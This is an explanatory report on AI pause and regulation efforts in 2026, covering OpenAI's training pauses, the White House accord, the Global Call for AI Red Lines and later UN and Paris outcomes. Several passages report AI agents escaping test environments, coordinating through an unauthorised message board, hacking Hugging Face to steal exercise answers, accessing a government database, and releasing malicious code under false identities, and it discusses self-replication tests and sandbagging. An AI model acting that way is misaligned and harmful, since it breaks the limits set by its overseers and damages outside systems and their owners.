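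On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The pause lasted two weeks, while staff strengthened the security of research systems and extended monitoring. OpenAI cited a security incident in July and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. After the two weeks, its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many other tasks involving Astra stayed on hold.

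OpenAI reported that these measures delayed its research, and estimated that the new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. The pause covered only some aspects of training, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September. Altman had said that the slowdown would affect later releases and not the next ones, according to Liu Xiaojie (2026) in *Slamming on the Brakes*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Liu also reports that some online commentators suspect laboratories might learn to blame safety pauses for training runs that had gone badly. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but it would have been hard for an outsider to tell.

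In September, the heads of AI companies began discussing slowing down together. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reports that Altman told a staff meeting OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. By 14 September, analysts at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, were assessing "new commitments" from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

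OpenAI then paused work again on its own, this time more broadly. After another incident on 20 September, it ended the affected training run. It later suspended all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company said it would resume after confirming that it had closed the security gap and testing the system further by attacking it. Work restarted on 1 October.

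This conditional pause lasted eleven days. Despite the fear that such pauses never end, this one did, because OpenAI chose a modest condition and judged for itself when it had met it. In 2023 the supporter of the letter had warned that a company that pauses "until" it believes things are safe faces competitive pressure to believe so quickly. The pause's length does not prove that OpenAI gave in to such pressure, since a gap in network security may take only days to close. Confirming that a model will not look for the next gap is much harder.

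On 29 September, while that pause was still in force, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord at the White House. It is formally called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and the companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company would take three main steps: adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories left open whether these steps might later become law, but for now the accord is not legally enforceable, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* notes. Amodei said at the meeting that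 the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

| | What it covers | Length | Trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter (request) | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, at all laboratories | At least six months | The race to build larger systems | All key actors, or governments if the companies do not act |
| Anthropic, 4 June 2026 (conditional offer) | Frontier development, at several laboratories in several countries | Not set | Not set | Each developer, if the others verifiably stop |
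| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Security incident and evidence about Astra | OpenAI |
| Company leaders, September (calls) | The pace of frontier development | Not settled | Warnings, resignations and security incidents | Rival companies together |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Eleven days | Security incident | OpenAI |
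| White House accord, 29 September | Internal controls and audits | Open-ended | Public fears and reports of incidents | The president and six companies |

OpenAI's two pauses lasted less than a month in total, while the letter's signatories wanted six months. The signatories also wanted a public and verifiable pause that every key actor joined, but OpenAI made each decision alone. It told the public about both pauses, but it announced the two-week August pause only after it had ended, and it described involving external organisations as a future step. The signatories wanted laboratories to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, while OpenAI used its pauses to repair its own systems.

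In September 2026 OpenAI went further than the 2023 letter in one respect. The signatories had asked only for a stop to training, but OpenAI suspended evaluation and tool use as well. Altman had complained at the time of the letter that the signatories overlooked the risks of what OpenAI was building on top of its models.

The accord is closer to the letter's other demands than to the pause. The 2023 signatories wanted outside experts to audit safety protocols shared by all the laboratories, whereas under the accord each company hires an auditor to check its own controls. The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop, and the US government has rejected that. Days before the signing, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government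 sites*).

### Campaigners or incidents?

During 2026 OpenAI's models repeatedly got out of the environments meant to contain them and acted on outside computer systems without permission. The company gave these incidents as a reason for both of its pauses, and Fortune (2026) also reported that it had stopped some training in response to the July incident. Because a company has reasons to present a pause as its own responsible choice, the details of the pauses are better evidence of its motives than its own explanation. Both times, OpenAI stopped the kinds of work that had become risky and restarted after strengthening the relevant controls. If it had been giving in to campaigners, it would probably have offered something closer to what they had asked for, such as a limit on the size of new models.

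Political pressure may still have affected the timing or the publicity. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) pairs the August slowdown with a threat of Senate action by Senator Bernie Sanders, and Condon writes that lawmakers and technology experts were pressing the laboratories to slow down. No laboratory announced a pause in 2023, when there was a campaign but no comparable incidents. Both were present in 2026, so it is impossible to say whether OpenAI would have stopped, or told anyone that it had, without three years of calls for pauses.

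The case for outside influence is stronger for the September calls. Siddiqui links Altman's remarks to resignations, security disclosures and widely shared warnings from former researchers. But the people involved were mostly from inside the industry, not staff of PauseAI or the Future of Life Institute. *Pacing the Frontier* also came from insiders. Three weeks after Pachocki signed it, OpenAI used the word "pacing" in the title of its August announcement. OpenAI may have taken the word from the letter, or Pachocki and his colleagues may already have been using it.

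Public opinion was probably the main influence on the White House accord. Rugaber and colleagues describe the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, when data centres faced local opposition from both parties, and Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026) mentions pressure from the public and lawmakers to regulate the industry. Campaigners may have helped to create those fears, but so did the incidents, and people who object to a data centre near their homes may not have heard of a six-month pause. This pressure led to a promise of audits, but no commitment to stop training AI systems.

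## Why did the Global Call for AI Red Lines set its date at the end of 2026?

The call's organisers defended the date by citing how fast AI was advancing, and listed diplomatic meetings that governments could use during 2026. Neither fully explains the choice, because the one forecast they cite implies an earlier deadline and some of the meetings will happen again in 2027.

### Who launched it and who signed

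Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the call on 22 September 2025 at a UN meeting in New York. The campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists three organisers: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed by the announcement. By mid-2026 the campaign counted over 300 people and 90 organisations.

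The organisers wanted signatories with diplomatic weight. Nine former heads of state or ministers, including Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, signed at the launch, as did ten Nobel laureates. PauseAI and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute also signed. Senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but their chief executives did not, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The Chinese AI company Z.ai is on the list of signatory organisations.

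This coalition affected the wording. In *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, a post announcing the call on an AI safety forum, the organisers explain that they left out the word "extinction" because it would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing, and wrote about losing meaningful human control instead. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French center, recalled that some colleagues had expected to finish the text within ten days of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It took seven months, and the final four paragraphs don't specify any red lines.

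### An agreement on prohibitions still to be chosen

The signatories wanted the red lines to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. They also wanted the lines to be clear and verifiable, and to hold every provider of advanced AI to the same thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies had promised to define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, but each company chooses its own. The organisers point out that nothing prevents a company from setting its threshold too high, or from setting none.

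The organisers endorsed no particular red lines because they wanted scientists and diplomats to work those out. The FAQ on their website gives two kinds of examples. Some would restrict what people do with AI, such as deploying weapons that kill without meaningful human control, running mass surveillance or social scoring, or deceiving users into thinking they are talking to a human. Others would restrict the systems themselves. Developers could not build a system that could copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation, or one that nobody could shut down immediately after losing control of it.

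Chinese and Western scientists who met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) had already issued a more specific text in 2024, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. According to Transformer, they wanted to ban autonomous replication, power-seeking, autonomous cyberattacks and "sandbagging", in which a system hides its abilities from testers. Many of them also signed the 2025 call. The organisers of that call probably gained signatures by leaving their list of prohibitions open, but governments would then have about fifteen months to choose the prohibitions and agree to them.

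### The forecast

In the FAQ, under "Why 2026?", the organisers write that waiting longer could leave less room for effective intervention while harm across borders becomes more likely. They mention models that deceive people or resist control, and the companies' own assessments that their newest models pose a medium to high risk of biological misuse. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) also tied the date to the pace of the technology.

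The only dated evidence in this answer is the forecast of self-replicating AI, which has a median date of 2027. The organisers add that experts thought this could happen "as early as late 2025", and they attribute the forecast to a safety evaluation that Google DeepMind published in 2024. They do not name the experts, say how many there were or explain how they made their estimates.

The FAQ also doesn't include the question that the experts answered. The wording matters because a system that passes a set of laboratory tests may still fail on the open internet, where owners defend their computers and block stolen accounts. The phrase "as early as late 2025" is ambiguous too, since it could be the most worried forecaster's guess or the low end of a combined estimate.

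Later evidence has mostly supported the forecast. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simplified versions of the tasks involved in self-replication, which its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes. Success rates rose from under 5 per cent in 2023 to more than 60 per cent by mid-2025, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, although the institute still thought real-world replication unlikely. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. The researchers had removed some security steps, as Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes. GLM-5.2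 comes from Z.ai, one of the organisations that signed the call.

A more cautious review published the same month, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", the weakest grade on its scale. It found two suitable studies, which pointed in opposite directions. The review covered only models available up to mid-2025, so its verdict is compatible with Zhou and Freeman's results on newer ones. The forecast looks reasonable so far, since its early date passed while AISI still considered real-world replication unlikely, and its median year has not yet begun.

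Gary Marcus wrote in *AI red lines* that he could not fully endorse the word "soon" in the call's forecast of AI far surpassing human capabilities, but he signed because he thought people had done too little about the risks. Someone with that view could want an agreement in 2026 regardless of the forecast, because governments were already late.

### The diplomatic calendar

The FAQ lists the meetings in a separate answer about next steps. Countries that already cooperate on AI through the G7 could promote red lines there, in the G20 and among the BRICS countries. A new UN scientific panel could publish a brief on which red lines are technically clear and verifiable. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, states could endorse a first set, turning the companies' Seoul promises into shared thresholds. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance could then consult scientists, companies and civil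 society, and summarise the results in a document at its Geneva meeting in July, which would leave diplomats the rest of the year to act on it.

This sequence helps to explain why the campaign began when it did, only a month after the UN General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue. It is a weaker reason for wanting to finish in 2026, since governments will hold the dialogue every year, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, mentions a session planned for 2027. The organisers could have drawn up much the same list for a different year.

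### Two standards for success

The last step on the list is far more modest than the call itself. The call asks governments to have finished negotiating and set up robust enforcement by the end of 2026. According to the FAQ, by then either a UN General Assembly resolution "could be initiated" that welcomes the red lines and invites negotiations, or ministers from a group of willing states could issue a joint statement launching negotiations for a binding treaty.

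An essay that accompanied the campaign, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, falls somewhere between the two. It describes the demand as a call for an international *political* agreement, which governments could presumably reach by declaration rather than treaty. A strong declaration might then count as success, though it would probably lack robust enforcement.

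Because there are two standards, the organisers could say their plan had worked if ministers launched negotiations in December, while a journalist relying on the text of the call could report that it had failed. Tegmark similarly judged the 2023 letter by a weaker standard than the one his institute had published. The red-lines organisers have a better defence. Their list treats the Delhi summit as still to come, so they must have written it before February 2026 and cannot have invented it to excuse a missed deadline. But they also caution that the FAQ may not reflect the views of every signatory, and the signatories put their names to the stronger demand.

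### Working backwards from 2027

The organisers did not publish a calculation linking the forecast to their date, so the one below is only an illustration. Suppose that AI systems become able to replicate by themselves in mid-2027, the middle of the forecast's median year, and that governments want a treaty in force by then. The organisers cite the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and chemical weapons as precedents. Their dates come from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, in its *Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* and its history of chemical weapons.

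| | Opened for signature | Entered into force | Gap | Signature needed for mid-2027 | In force if signed at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | 3 December 1997 | 1 March 1999 | About 15 months | April 2026 | Spring 2028 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | About 51 months | April 2023 | Spring 2031 |

At the pace of the Mine Ban Treaty, governments would have had to sign in April 2026, about seven months after the launch. At the pace of the Chemical Weapons Convention, they would have had to sign in April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter. These dates don't include time for negotiation, which took 12 years for chemical weapons. If governments did only what the FAQ proposes for December 2026, they would start negotiating about six months before the assumed arrival date.

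The end of 2026 therefore does not follow from the forecast alone. If self-replicating AI had arrived in late 2025, even the faster treaty would have needed signatures in the autumn of 2024. If it arrives in mid-2030, a treaty signed at the end of 2026 would be in time only at the faster pace. A median is also a risky date to plan around, because a treaty that enters into force on that date has roughly an even chance of being late.

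A treaty can have effects before it enters into force, so an agreement at the end of 2026 could have been useful in 2027. Governments can pass national laws while they wait for other countries to ratify, and companies may change their policies once they see which rules are coming. This is a reason to agree as early as possible, but it would support a date in June 2026 or March 2027 just as well. Perhaps the organisers chose the earliest date they thought governments would take seriously.

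### Objections at the launch

Transformer's report on the launch noted that the statement did not specify what the red lines should be. A critic on an AI safety forum found that almost none of the examples in the FAQ had a clear trigger. AI systems could arguably already help with weapons of mass destruction, and models were improving gradually on tests of self-replication, with no obvious place to draw the line. The critic invented bad red lines, such as a ban on AI that takes water from communities short of it, and argued that nothing in the call distinguished them from the real examples. The critic expected people who had signed with very different policies in mind to end up in conflict.

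One of the organisers replied that the call was a first step and that even an arbitrary threshold is useful. A limit of one chance in 10,000 of a catastrophe each year for an aircraft or a nuclear plant could as easily have been ten times higher or lower, but having a limit matters more than the exact number. A technical body could revise the AI thresholds as the science improved. The organisers have since made some examples more precise. The one on hacking now covers autonomous attacks on well-defended critical infrastructure, and finding and using software flaws faster than defenders can fix them.

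This is a good answer to the charge that thresholds are pointless, but a weaker defence of the date. Somebody would still have to choose the numbers, and the organiser conceded that negotiating them could be painful. Long before the deadline, the organiser already considered the campaign's roughly 300 media mentions a good result, even if the policy never came about.

Another objection concerned verification. The organisers had cited the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can cooperate. A reader of the launch post replied that the convention had no means of verification, and that the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. Segerie answered that the call mentions verification and enforcement because the organisers knew this history. An agency able to inspect AI companies, he argued, would already help a great deal. The organisers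 later added the Chemical Weapons Convention to the FAQ as an example of a treaty with a verification body.

It is harder to establish what an AI system will do than to count chemical shells. Two days after the launch, Yoshua Bengio presented the call to the UN Security Council and said that agreements would need new verification technology, which researchers were still working on (transcript in United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). The companion essay puts the burden on developers to prove that their systems will not cross a red line, and concedes that for many current language models "probably they cannot". Those developers would have to redesign their systems. If governments had enforced such a red line by the end of 2026, it would have worked much like the conditional pauses that PauseAI wants.

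On the day of the launch, Transformer predicted that the call would achieve little in practice, mainly because of American opposition. At the Security Council meeting, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". But China's representative urged countries to reach a consensus on global AI governance, according to the UN's summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

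The organisers reply in the FAQ that willing countries can go first. Middle powers and campaigners, for example, produced the Mine Ban Treaty although the largest military powers refused to join. The organisers also argue that rivals share an interest in avoiding disasters, and note that the American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The comparison with mines is limited because a country that joined the Mine Ban Treaty could destroy its own mines whatever the United States did. A red-lines treaty without the United States would not directly bind OpenAI, Google or Anthropic in their home country, where they train many of the models that worry the campaigners. Members could still ban the sale of models that crossed the lines, which would give American companies a reason to comply. But a sales ban would do little against a system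 that spreads over the internet by itself, and the only dated forecast in the organisers' case for 2026 concerns that danger.

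## How much of the end-of-2026 demand had been met by December 2026?

On 6 December 2026, the deadline in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* was still 25 days away. Governments had not agreed on a set of prohibitions for AI, and there was no public sign that any group of them had opened negotiations on one. Most of what they had adopted dated from September or later and consisted of promises to test models, report incidents and keep systems under human control.

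### Delhi and Geneva

The organisers had hoped that states would endorse a first set of red lines at the Delhi summit in February 2026, guided by a brief from the new UN scientific panel. But the General Assembly did not approve the 40-member panel until 12 February, by 117 votes to 2 and over strong American objections, as the Associated Press reported in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The summit took place the same month, so the panel could not have prepared a brief for delegates in time.

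States do not appear to have endorsed any red lines without an international agreement. In late July the organisers' own record of their progress included a workshop they had held in Delhi during the summit, but no commitment by states. The organisers would almost certainly have included a success of that size.

The organisers had also hoped that the UN dialogue in Geneva in July would end with a list of red lines. It most likely did not, though the evidence is indirect. The title of a July briefing from the think tank Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), does not suggest a consensus on prohibitions. In November, governments and companies meeting in Paris named five efforts that had laid the groundwork for their cooperation, including the 2024 Seoul commitments and a G7 meeting at Evian. The list, which the French presidency published in its *Paris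 Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes neither Delhi nor Geneva. They did not present the list as complete, but an agreed set of red lines from Geneva would have been an obvious thing to build on.

The panel did publish a brief in September on the risks of misaligned AI agents, meaning agents that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the brief's account of a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The account is useful to anyone drafting a red line, but the organisers had wanted scientists to say which lines could be drawn.

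### One vote on nuclear weapons

By then the General Assembly had already come close to adopting one of the campaign's examples. In late 2025 it passed a resolution from its disarmament committee on AI in nuclear command and control systems, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The draft in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of these systems until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons. The committee had approved the draft by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

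The campaign can take little credit for this. The draft is dated 16 October 2025, 24 days after the launch, and diplomats had presumably started work on it before the launch. Such resolutions do not bind states, and this one had no means of enforcement.

The vote is more interesting as a test of the organisers' argument that red lines are the "lowest common denominator" on which rival states can agree. Their best example is nuclear launch, because the American and Chinese leaders had already agreed in 2024 that humans should stay in control. Yet the United States and Russia both opposed the resolution, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). The American government had changed since 2024 and may have objected to some other part of the text. Even so, the earlier agreement on the principle was evidently not enough to get the United States to vote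 for a multilateral statement of it.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the broadest political statement of the year. Its signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. The Norwegian prime minister headed the list, followed by Finland's president and prime minister. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa also signed, as did the foreign ministers of Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day, when the Dutch government released the text.

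The signatories asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before a model's release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region had access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

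The third request comes closest to what the campaign wanted but still falls far short of it. A red line would require a developer to stop if its system reached the threshold, while the leaders' proposal would only have governments hold a meeting. The leaders also specified no thresholds, prohibited nothing, and set no date for the institution. They asked companies for "mandatory" testing, but the text doesn't identify anyone who would make it compulsory.

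The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the call, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The absence of the United States and China matters most because nearly all the leading developers are based there. France's absence is odd because it was about to chair a Security Council meeting on the same subject. Le Monde Informatique covered the call under the headline *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* ("Call to strengthen control of AI").

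### The Security Council briefing

As Council president in September, France called a high-level meeting on AI and international security for the 23rd. The Council had discussed AI before, including a year earlier, but the Center on International Cooperation describes this as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. Yoshua Bengio, now co-chair of the UN scientific panel, briefed the members, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

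Amodei came closest to proposing a red line. He suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also wanted ways for states to verify one another's commitments, and common tests for loss-of-control risks. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and keep them safe. His demand is conditional, much like PauseAI's, but he did not say who would judge the evidence.

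Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way of reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Delangue, whose company was the victim of the July attack, wanted developers to share complete records of what their agents had done. He also warned against basing decisions on frightening stories about AI.

The governments were further apart than the briefers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Shang and Tan (2026) reported for Xinhua in *Security Council Discusses AI Development and Responses to Security Risks* that he also said rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. His position was slightly milder than his total rejection of centralised international control a year earlier, because he now left room for dialogue.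 But it ruled out what the campaign was asking for.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He also wanted technology companies to submit to public regulation. But the United States was not the only obstacle. Fu's speech did not commit China to any particular limit on its own developers, and China signed neither the leaders' call nor the Paris text that followed in November.

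Among the other permanent members, France urged countries to write common rules within the UN, and Britain's foreign secretary argued for regulation and company transparency. Shang and Tan also report that Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls. Any permanent member can veto a Council resolution, so the Council could not have adopted binding red lines in 2026 given the American and Russian positions.

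### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China reached an arrangement that the Center on International Cooperation calls "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents". According to the red-lines organisers, Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for guardrails on AI at a summit earlier in the year.

A deal on incidents covers what happens after something has gone wrong, whereas a red line is meant to stop a developer before that point. The deal is still more than the two countries were willing to accept in a larger group. It may also be a necessary first step, because two governments that cannot agree on what counts as an incident are unlikely to agree that a company has crossed a red line.

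### The Paris declaration

On 9 November President Macron hosted a meeting that ended with governments and companies signing a joint declaration. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. France, Britain and Japan had not signed the September call, so this was some progress, but only five of the 20 countries on the first September list signed in Paris.

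The text is more detailed than the leaders' call. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and say they will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Policymakers promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, "including during training and internal use".

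The shutdown promise resembles one of the campaign's examples, a ban on developing systems that nobody could immediately terminate after losing control of them. The Paris version calls for developers to install a switch but does not forbid them from building a system that might get around it. It also covers only operations within the developer's control, which would not include an escaped copy of a model. The signatories also committed to sharing information and early warnings about incidents, and they saw value in strengthening existing reporting arrangements. They left open whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

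*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French Center for AI Safety, which helps run the red-lines campaign, said the declaration lacked teeth. It also points out that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

### Measured against the two standards

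Governments had met neither the call's own demand nor the weaker step on the organisers' list, which was to open negotiations.

| | What would meet it | Closest step by 6 December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline demand: agreement | Governments agree on prohibitions for AI | Resolution on human control of nuclear systems, 2025 | No: one use of AI, not binding, opposed by the United States and Russia |
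| Headline demand: enforcement | Operational red lines with robust enforcement | Paris promises on testing and shutdown | No |
| Weaker step: resolution | The General Assembly takes up a text that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations | None known | Not so far |
| Weaker step: ministers | Willing states launch negotiations for a binding treaty | Leaders' call of September 2026 | No, though similar in form |

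By December, the main demand could no longer be met in time. Even if ministers had signed a treaty then, setting up enforcement would have taken months at least.

Governments came closer to the weaker step, but the text of their September joint statement does not meet it. The statement, which remains open to other countries, commits the leaders who signed it to "explore" an institution, not to negotiate a treaty with a list of prohibitions. If they follow through, they may well need a treaty to give the institution any power to verify, and people may later see the call as the start of that process, though that would be a generous reading.

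Governments could still have taken the weaker step of signing a declaration before the end of the month, since that needs only a willing group and a day to sign, but they seemed to be planning for later. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. After the Paris meeting, Britain planned to take international AI standards to the group in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). European Union ministers were still calling for a global pact on AI safety on 1 December, as BriefTea reported in *EU ministers demand global AI safety pact after Anthropic warning*, so talks on one had probably not begun.

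### A new date from the UN secretary-general

In late November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked governments to draw up a "globally inclusive framework" for managing AI's dangers within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He argued that humanity needs international oversight to keep control of the technology. The year ends in late November 2027, counted from the report of his call on 24 November.

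Guterres's demand is separate from the red-lines campaign's, although both are addressed to governments, have similar motives and set deadlines eleven months apart. The campaign's signatories chose the end-of-2026 date, and he cannot postpone it on their behalf. He also asked for a framework for managing risks, which could consist entirely of shared tests, incident reports and regular meetings, without any prohibitions. Governments could therefore meet his demand in full without meeting the campaign's.

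Guterres's call is better understood as a second demand with a target date, one that asks for less and comes from a more powerful speaker. It is more achievable than the red lines were, because governments have already promised parts of it in New York and Paris. It is less clear that the "globally inclusive" part is achievable, given what Kratsios told the Security Council. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, the same day as the campaign's deadline, so he will no longer be in office to press for it.

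The new date may still make it easier for the red-lines organisers to move on from their end-of-2026 deadline, because they could present 2027 as the year to put prohibitions into a framework that governments are already writing. They are not known to have announced any change to their own date since September, and their centre's complaint about Paris was about the declaration's content. The Future of Life Institute, which had no deadline of its own, responded similarly. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

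### Campaign or incidents?

In the ten months after the launch, the organisers reported engaging diplomats from more than twenty countries and holding six workshops in five countries within six months. Representatives of the European Union, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark attended. UNESCO's network of civil-society groups and academics set up a subgroup on red lines.

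The organisers also report that the same six areas of risk came up "independently" at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. That agreement is encouraging for anyone who wants a treaty, but it may be less independent than the organisers suggest, because the same campaign convened all the workshops. Some of their other evidence is weaker. Under developments since the launch, they list Pope Francis and the American vice-president, JD Vance, among leaders who have supported binding international guardrails. Francis died in April 2025, five months before the launch, and any support from Vance had no visible effect on what his government said at the UN.

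All this work produced contacts and discussion, but no known commitment by a government to a red line. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, explains that France called the Security Council meeting because serious accidents had happened that summer. Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models got past the barriers between them and the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to an exercise they had been set. In a second series of incidents, versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities.

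A minister's account of his own motives isn't conclusive, but other evidence is consistent with it. The leaders' call mentions AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese signed the call and two days later disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

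The governments' promises also suggest that the campaign was not their main influence. They promised incident reports, independent tests and shutdown mechanisms, which an official would ask for after learning that a model had escaped from a test. A government persuaded mainly by the campaign would more likely have asked for prohibitions, but neither the leaders' call nor the Paris declaration contains the phrase "red lines".

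The timing is less conclusive than it looks, because world leaders meet in New York every September. But the annual schedule doesn't explain the increase in attention to AI, which came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate in 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. More capable AI models probably explain much of the increase, though their effect is hard to separate from that of the incidents, since a weaker model could not have broken into Hugging Face. The leaders also cited warnings from scientists and executives that AI development might outpace the ability to manage its risks.

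Those warnings had become much blunter. The organisers had avoided the word "extinction" in 2025, but a year later Amodei told the Security Council that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

The best evidence for the campaign's influence is that the red-lines organisers had suggested an international body to verify that AI systems comply with agreed limits, and in September the leaders of some 20 countries agreed to explore something similar. Bengio is another connection between the two efforts, since he signed on to the campaign and then briefed the Council. But PauseAI had proposed such a body years before, and company executives had also called for international oversight. Of the eight governments and blocs that the organisers name as workshop participants, four (the European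 Commission, Canada, Denmark and Singapore) were on the first list of signatories to the September agreement. Norway and Finland, whose leaders headed that list, are not among the eight.

The incidents therefore explain most of when governments acted and what they promised. The campaign may have helped by giving officials ideas about thresholds and verification that they could use at short notice, though they could have found the same ideas elsewhere. Barrot, who supports international rules, wrote two months before the campaign's deadline that the Council meeting was the first stage of an irreversible effort to regulate AI, but that this effort "will take time".

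## What happened to the 2026 date for a treaty on autonomous weapons?

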